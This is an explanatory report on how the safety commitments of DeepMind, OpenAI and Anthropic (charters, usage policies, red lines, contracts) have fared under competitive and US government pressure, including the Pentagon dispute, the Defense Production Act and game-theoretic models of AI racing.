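# Do AI labs founded on safety keep their commitments when governments press them?

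## What safety-first labs promised, and what governments can demand

A safety-first lab is an AI developer whose founders gave the danger of advanced AI as a main reason for starting it. The three best-known are DeepMind, founded in London in 2010; OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015; and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021. All three now build frontier models, the most capable general AI models, and have published limits on what they will build, sell or release. Those limits have since come under pressure from faster-moving rivals and from governments, above all that of the United States, which wanted to use the models for military and intelligence work or to have a say over their release. Whether a limit holds depends largely on where the company wrote it down and on the legal power behind the request to drop it.

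### Why they built what they feared

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind to build a general artificial intelligence. Legg had ended his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence by discussing its dangers, and in a 2011 interview he ranked AI as the number one risk of the century. The argument for building it anyway was the potential benefit, and Hassabis has long described the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014. The company now describes its work in milder terms than Legg did. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes Google DeepMind as "working to ensure AI benefits everyone", with a brief mention of responsibility and safety.

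OpenAI's founders were more explicit about the danger and the remedy. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, had already called AI arguably the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2015). The founders proposed a leading lab without shareholders, which could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Its backers pledged $1 billion. In 2018 OpenAI added that it had to work at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

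Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues over disagreements about safety and direction, and they founded Anthropic. The company describes advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence, but argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who worry about it should be at the frontier. Anthropic finished training the first version of its model, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, citing safety testing and a wish not to set off an AI race.

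The OpenAI and Anthropic arguments share a weakness. Both labs treat staying near the frontier of AI development as part of their case for safety, so a limit that would make either lab fall behind also undercuts its reason for existing. Each new lab that enters the field because AI is "coming anyway" also makes that premise slightly more true.

### Five kinds of commitment

OpenAI made the most striking promise of the three labs in its 2018 charter. It feared that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with no time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance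 that the project would succeed within two years, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

OpenAI has never invoked the clause, and it is hard to see how anyone could have held the company to it, because OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival had come to AGI. The threshold is also unclear. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) shows that the leading companies define AGI differently, and it cites a suggestion by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. Competition law is another difficulty, since Felstead lists agreements between rivals to restrict output among those that could draw antitrust scrutiny.

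A charter is also easy to supersede. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had presented the clause as part of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists new principles, leaves it out. Its nearest passage says OpenAI expects that it will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI's position is slightly unclear, because the old charter was still on its website in June 2026, when OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work. Altman kept the option of changing those as well, and promised only to be open about when, how and why.

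OpenAI has also changed its mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company eventually removed the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) dates the largest cut to 2024, when OpenAI reduced several sentences to one that does not mention safety. Even the launch announcement has changed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both reproduce a version in which OpenAI hopes to spread AI as widely "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's own page now lacks "safely". This small edit may be only stylistic.

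A usage policy is a developer's published rules on what customers may do with its models. The policy binds customers, but the company can change it at any time, as OpenAI did in January 2024 when it removed a ban on military use. Some companies also declare red lines, which are uses they say they will not permit for any customer, including a government. Anthropic's two red lines in its dealings with the military are mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

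In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its models, usually by tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Until February 2026, the RSP contained a pause pledge, under which Anthropic would stop training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind its models. A framework is specific enough for outsiders to check the company's conduct against it, but the company's leadership can revise it and remove the commitments they were checking.

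Neither side can change a contract term alone, and a lab can enforce it, but only for as long as the customer wants to keep the contract. Anthropic wrote its two red lines into a $200 million agreement with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) in July 2025, and the Pentagon accepted them. Then in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts adopt "any lawful use" language within 180 days. This language lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits set by the company.

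A lab's governance structure determines who may change its other commitments. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns so that the pursuit of profit would not lead it to make a dangerous release, and Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its directors. Changing a structure involves lawyers, investors and sometimes state officials, so it takes longer than editing a commitment on a web page. OpenAI still managed to remove its cap in its 2025 restructuring.

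### The powers of the US government

The government's simplest power is that of a customer, who can offer a contract on its own terms or take its business away. In a late February 2026 post, President Trump directed every federal agency to "immediately cease all use of Anthropic's technology" (Republic World, 2026).

A supply chain risk label is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. It bars the product from covered government work, including work done by contractors. A lab can then lose other companies' business as well as the government's, even if those companies have no dispute with it.

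The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute from 1950, can make an unwilling company deal with the government. It once also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, so the Act no longer offers a direct way to seize a model. Three parts of the Act survive, including Title III, which provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and Title VII, which includes a power to gather information. The Biden administration used the Title VII power in an order, no longer in force, that made AI companies report on their training runs, the results of attempts to make their models misbehave, and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

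Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers to compel companies under Title I of the act. A priority order moves the government to the front of the queue for something a company already sells. For an AI company, that means supplying the same model through the same interface, but sooner. Agencies use priority orders regularly, and the law on them is settled. The second power, allocation, lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose research Rozenshtein draws on.

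The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that before using this power, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. This test suits copper better than software, because a company can copy software at will, though the chips that run it are scarce.

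On February 24, 2026, Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, which made it a practical question whether Title I can override a lab's limits. Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on what the government orders. If it ordered Claude without the contractual limits, it would argue that the weights and capabilities are the same and only the terms of sale differ. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it sells an unrestricted Claude to nobody. Federal rules let a company turn down an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language "arguably" favors the government.

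An order to retrain Claude to remove restrictions it learned in training would be harder to defend legally, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could cite the DPA's definition of services, which covers the development of critical technology. But under the major questions doctrine, courts are skeptical when an agency claims vast authority from ambiguous wording. Anthropic might also argue that training a model is expression protected by the First Amendment, though the law on that is unsettled. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to order. However, the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps, while the DPA explicitly grants a power to compel, so the government would start from a stronger position than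 the FBI did.

The DPA threat never reached a court. A company that defied an order would risk criminal penalties, and Rozenshtein expects it would comply under protest and ask a judge for emergency relief. Lawfare reported that by the Friday deadline, the administration had apparently dropped the DPA in favor of the supply chain risk label. The two are difficult to reconcile, since the label implies that Claude is a hazard and using the DPA implies that the military cannot do without it.

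Most of the Defense Production Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts with a priority rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The stopgap funding law of September 2026 moved the expiry date to December 11 through a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). A House bill would limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It cleared its committee 41–0 in April 2026 but had no Senate counterpart by mid-August.

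Export controls restrict who can receive a product or technology. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, and it can also treat releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A company that cannot separate its users by nationality may therefore have to withdraw a product from everyone. Anthropic suspended two of its models under such pressure in June 2026.

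Secrecy and surveillance orders are less visible to the public. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it would harm national security. Foreign intelligence law lets the government compel communications providers to hand over messages. The FBI can also demand some customer records by letter, without a judge's approval, and usually forbids the company to disclose the demand. The public record of what the government has asked of AI labs is therefore probably incomplete.

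Governments can pressure labs informally without any statute, though the pressure works better when there is one they could invoke. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials at the February 24 meeting threatened Anthropic with both the label and the DPA. Baker had observed that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage." Rozenshtein applies this point to Hegseth, arguing that he did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior.

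### Three demands that are easy to confuse

A government can demand to use a model without the developer's limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. That demand conflicts with usage policies, red lines and contract terms.

Governments may also want to test a model before release, for instance to see how well it can break into computer networks. Officials need access and time to do this. A safety-first lab gives up little in principle by agreeing, because outside testing serves the same purpose as its own safety framework. It may still object to the delay, or to what officials do with what they learn.

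When a government controls who gets a model, it takes the release decision away from the company. The government may be more cautious than the lab, in which case no safety promise is at stake, or it may simply favor different customers. A lab can refuse unlimited military use, welcome testing and fight a ban on sales without contradicting itself, and a government can make all three demands of the same company within a few months.

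The six cases that follow run from Google's 2018 pledge on weapons to the government's control of model releases in 2026. For each, we ask whether the commitment survived, in what form, and what the company lost in the process. The form matters because a company can keep the words of a promise while narrowing their meaning, or delete a public rule and put part of it into a private contract. The company may lose a contract, delay a product or see staff leave, and a lab that has never faced such a setback has given little evidence of what it would do under pressure.

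## Why competition makes restraint hard to keep

An AI lab that limits itself bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the main benefit, a lower risk of disaster. If its rivals carry on as before, the lab may lose customers and staff without making the world much safer. This is a collective action problem: each lab does better by not restraining itself, though all would do better if they all showed restraint. Anthropic has made this argument about its own pause pledge. Researchers have built several models of the problem, and in most of them competition pushes labs to move faster. The models differ on how much one careful lab can achieve and on whether knowing more about each other makes labs safer or more reckless.

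### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does. The "enmity" e measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

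Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting safety. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, where e is the enmity between teams, so the team gains ε × e × safety/μ. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins. Each team has a 1/n chance of winning, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of μ/(e × n), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety is therefore lower when there are more teams or more enmity, and higher when skill matters more.

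The model's formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk here because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but in this case it can lower it slightly because a weak winner becomes less likely. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

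The model simplifies by assuming that teams choose once, one team wins everything, and no team can respond to what a rival does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for all the firms. A lab that expected to escape the worst of the damage would have more reason to race.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and merging them where possible. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it would have had a similar effect, but each new safety-first lab added a team. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which adding firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety toward speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected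 value for them.

### A worked example with two labs

A smaller example shows how much depends on enmity. Two labs each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk. A lab's payoff is

P(no disaster) × [P(win) + P(lose) × s]

where s is the value to it of a rival's safe win, or 1 minus the enmity in the model above. The probability of avoiding disaster is 0.95 if both labs restrain themselves, 0.85 if one races and 0.70 if both do. A lab that races alone wins with probability 0.8. Otherwise the odds are even.

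| What the lab and its rival do | s = 0 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.8, with a penalty of 0.05 for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.475 | 0.855 | 0.805 |
| Lab races, rival restrains | 0.68 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Lab restrains, rival races | 0.17 | 0.714 | 0.664 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

At s = 0, each lab does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (0.68 against 0.475) or races (0.35 against 0.17). Both labs therefore race and get 0.35 each, although each would get 0.475 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At s = 0.8, each lab does better by holding back, whether its rival holds back (0.855 against 0.816) or races (0.714 against 0.63), so neither needs a promise from the other. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay, disputes the common label for the real race. In this example, whether the label fits depends on how much each lab minds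 losing.

A government might penalize any restrained lab by 0.05, perhaps by canceling a contract. Each lab would then gain by racing if the other held back (0.816 against 0.805). But once one lab races, the other does better to hold back (0.664 against 0.63). In the stable outcome, one lab holds back and the other races, and the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 15%. If the penalty exceeds 0.084, both labs race and the risk is 30%. Government pressure can therefore end mutual restraint even between labs that care a great deal about safety, and a fairly small penalty is enough if the gains from restraint were small to begin with.

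### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to such incentives. Volunteers played online in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which were split evenly if the players tied.

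A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each over an average game of nine rounds, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each.

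The researchers recruited 471 people and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. The results supported neither of the two main predictions they had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often with a 90% maximum as with 60%, and their appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after these null results. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. In a simple version of the analysis, this raised the odds about 2.4 times, but in the preregistered model the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The evidence on falling behind is weaker. Only one of the two most detailed versions of the main analysis shows a significant effect of race position (p = 0.048),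 and only after rounds in which both players chose Safe. In the simpler versions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these associations as causal. The experiment also left out the shared danger that makes AI development a collective action problem, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. It gives some support to the idea that people match a rival's recklessness, but rather little to the idea that falling behind drives them to take risks.

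### What one careful lab can change

A lab might accept that racing is bad and still argue that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this argument for three labs. It models a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs finish this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power they use for research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

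In this model, labs race for two reasons. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because its rivals bear the rest, and arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that lowers its measure of accumulated risk by 0.083, whereas a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough under a common rule.

If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule while the others remain free to choose, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction still matters, but Gan calculates that it is only 27% of the reduction from a common rule. With a smaller prize, however, the rivals might speed up instead.

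These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk starts at 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference.

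In the model, safety measures also work less well if they do not limit speed. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to 54%, because the labs would also put more into research. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. He concludes that the accord could reduce risk somewhat but would not slow the race.

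### When rivals can restrain each other

Racing is not inevitable even among companies that care only about profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, set out when it is rational to cooperate, by which they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Let p be a lab's confidence that its rival will cooperate. The lab should cooperate if

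p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if only the rival cooperates, and d if neither does. The lab's incentive to cooperate therefore grows with its trust in the rival and with the gains from mutual restraint. It also grows if being exploited costs less, if exploiting a careful rival pays less, or if a race is worse for everyone.

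In the two-lab example, trust doesn't help at s = 0, because each lab gets a higher payoff from racing whatever its rival does. Trust matters only once something else makes it less profitable to race while the rival holds back. For example, if customers leave a lab that does this, its payoff falls from 0.68 to 0.43. Each lab then does better to hold back if it is more than 80% sure that the other will.

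In other industries, regulation, liability and customers usually keep companies from neglecting safety. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. AI companies have weaker incentives to be safe because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Industry self-regulation has a mixed record. The US nuclear industry's inspection body has done better than the chemical industry's program, possibly because a government regulator backs it. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that their pessimism depends on a first-mover advantage, which may turn out to be small in AI.

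Labs that can watch each other over time have another reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Let g be the pace of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the danger from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is stable and constant racing is not. Between these thresholds, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

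This result is more hopeful than the one-shot race, but only if the firms recognize the danger and can see each other's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay between building an AI system and deploying it makes cooperation harder, because a firm can build up a hidden lead. Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises the risk, but their teams choose only once, so learning about a close rival can only tempt them to cut corners. If firms keep choosing, each can punish a rival for speeding up, and the prospect of punishment discourages cheating. So it probably helps if labs can verify each other's conduct, even if rankings of who is ahead do harm.

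In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to the end. Hassabis and Amodei described a competitor-contingent commitment, which binds a company only if its rivals accept the same limit. Such a commitment protects a lab against losing ground, but if each lab waits for the others, none has to stop.

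### The "race to the top"

Anthropic has popularized the opposite idea, that competition can spread restraint. If a leading lab shows that a safe product can also succeed commercially, customers and potential employees will favor it, regulators will take its practices as a model, and rivals will have to follow. This would change the payoffs just as the departing customers did in the example above.

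A race to the top on safety seems to work best for problems that customers notice. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that unreliable models upset buyers and that when one company fixes a problem, others feel pressure to follow. But it notes that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer becomes safe enough. Anthropic also may not have caused rivals to adopt similar frameworks, since, as Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics*, shared pressure from regulators could also explain the similarity.

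The race to the top also assumes that important customers want the more careful supplier. When a government demands a model without the developer's limits, its contracts reward whichever lab gives up the most. The idea may still hold among ordinary businesses, but the Pentagon can push labs to loosen their limits.

### If a rival state will build it anyway

The companies discussed so far are ones that a single government could, in principle, bind with a common rule. The argument about China adds that a rival state will build advanced AI whatever American labs do, and that its success would be disastrous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. In the two-lab example, the argument puts s near 0 for the rival that matters most, and American law cannot restrain that rival. Whether a lab may excuse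 its conduct by saying that someone else would do the same is a separate moral question.

The premise that China is close behind has good support, though estimates of the gap vary with the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), the gap has "effectively closed" and the lead has changed hands several times since early 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7%. A small difference in scores can still take months to make up, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

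More recent evidence also suggests a gap of months. In July, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put it at a few months. That month the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. A company can choose benchmarks that suit its model, so this comparison probably overstates Kimi K3's performance. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. All these comparisons cover released models, and labs may have stronger ones they have not deployed.

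Gan's common rule would add 51 months to the takeoff period. If American labs slowed down that much on their own, they would lose their short lead well before the delay ended, but a delay of a few weeks would not erase it. Chinese progress may also depend partly on American progress. DW mentions accusations of intellectual property theft, and to the extent that Chinese labs copy American models, slower American progress would slow them too.

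A small gap also does not show that racing is the best response. *Against racing to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the expected benefits of racing at much lower risk. Coordination would not be simple, however. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes several organizations near the frontier in each country. An agreement between governments would have to bind all of them, and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

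The argument about competition with rival states is mainly about how fast American labs develop AI, and it gives less reason to drop limits on how customers use it. A lab that refuses to let its model run autonomous weapons can train the next model just as quickly, unless it loses money, chips or staff by refusing. To justify dropping such a limit, a government would need to show that the use matters to its security and that no other supplier can support it.

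## Google and DeepMind: the pledge not to build weapons

The oldest of these commitments dates from January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind for $600 million. Perrigo (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that Hassabis obtained a promise that Google would never use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. When Perrigo described the promise to him as part of a signed contract, Hassabis did not dispute it.

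The founders also wanted a say over their most powerful technology. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, which gave an Ethics Board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind might build. One source told Hodson that the agreement had solid legal force, and another said all three founders sat on the board, but the companies did not publish its membership.

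Neither condition seems to have lasted. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google refused. When those talks ended in 2021, The Verge, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that a different board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. It is unclear what happened to the original board or when the military promise lapsed. By 2025, though, Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the US and Israeli militaries. Google had merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023, which made it harder to tell which technology the promise covered.

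A contract between a company and its owner is a weak safeguard. Once Google owned DeepMind, it controlled both sides of the agreement, unless the founders had kept a personal right to enforce it. No public report mentions such a right.

### Project Maven and the 2018 Principles

Google's pledge came out of a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze drone footage. Google joined in September 2017 and supplied tools that helped analysts detect and identify objects in the images. It worked through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, an arrangement that The Intercept (2018) described as an attempt to conceal Google's role. Google's executives said the work was non-offensive and would save lives, while critics pointed out that better image analysis could also improve the targeting of drone strikes.

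Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. But in internal emails that The Intercept obtained, Google's business development team expected revenue of $15 million at first, rising to $250 million a year.

The contract became public in March 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that in April about 4,000 employees signed a letter declaring that "Google should not be in the business of war", and that a dozen resigned. A source told Firstpost that more than 4,600 had signed and at least 13 had resigned. On June 1, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The protest changed who built Maven but did not stop the program. The data company Palantir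 later took over the work, and its Maven Smart System eventually included Anthropic's Claude.

Google published its AI Principles six days after Greene's announcement. A section headed "Applications we will not pursue" listed weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to ...". Google also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. It would go ahead with other technologies that might do harm only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

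The pledge allowed some military work. Google said it would continue to work with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. It also said it would adapt its approach as it learned.

In July 2018 DeepMind and its three founders went further on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They signed a public pledge, organized by the Future of Life Institute, not to help anyone develop, make, trade or use them. Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed it.

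In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the Principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so its chances of winning may not have been very good.

### The 2025 revision

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change and defended it days later in an Axios interview, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). His two main reasons were that a few companies no longer controlled the technology, since capable models, including Chinese and open-source ones, were now widely available, and that geopolitics had changed. He said that with "Western democratic values" under threat, Google had a duty to help where it was especially capable, and mentioned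 defenses against cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, he said, though some countries were building them.

Hassabis told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. This is only partly right, because the 2018 Principles included that test but also ruled out weapons, and surveillance that broke international norms, whatever the benefits. In 2025 Google began applying the test to uses it had ruled out.

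Alex Turner, a research scientist who quit Google DeepMind in 2026, makes a similar criticism in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He argues that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it cannot talk itself out of it later. Outsiders can also check much less under a case-by-case test, since Google makes the assessment itself and rarely publishes it.

### What the Pentagon has bought

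In July 2025, five months after the revision, Google signed its next major AI agreement with the Pentagon. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In September 2026, The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", according to Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. All four contracts also provided for the company and the military to share information with each other. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, and the government had not yet released the documents on Google's classified work.

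In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI for unclassified work, with Google's Gemini as the first model. According to press reports that Turner cited to colleagues, by February 2026 Google had agreed to allow "all lawful purposes" for this unclassified work and had removed some of the model's restrictions.

Google then amended its contract with the Pentagon on April 27, 2026, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The amendment allowed the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", terms similar to those OpenAI and xAI had already accepted. On May 1, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight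 Under Scrutiny* (2026).

The reported terms state that the technology is "not intended for" and "should not be used for" the two uses that had caused most concern, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say this wording creates no enforceable obligation. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, a source inside Google told The Information that the company has no veto over how the government uses its models.

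Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said Google's contract also requires it to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He found no such requirement in the published parts of OpenAI's contract, and thought OpenAI had won some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance that Google had not. The full contracts are secret, however, and other clauses could change the comparison.

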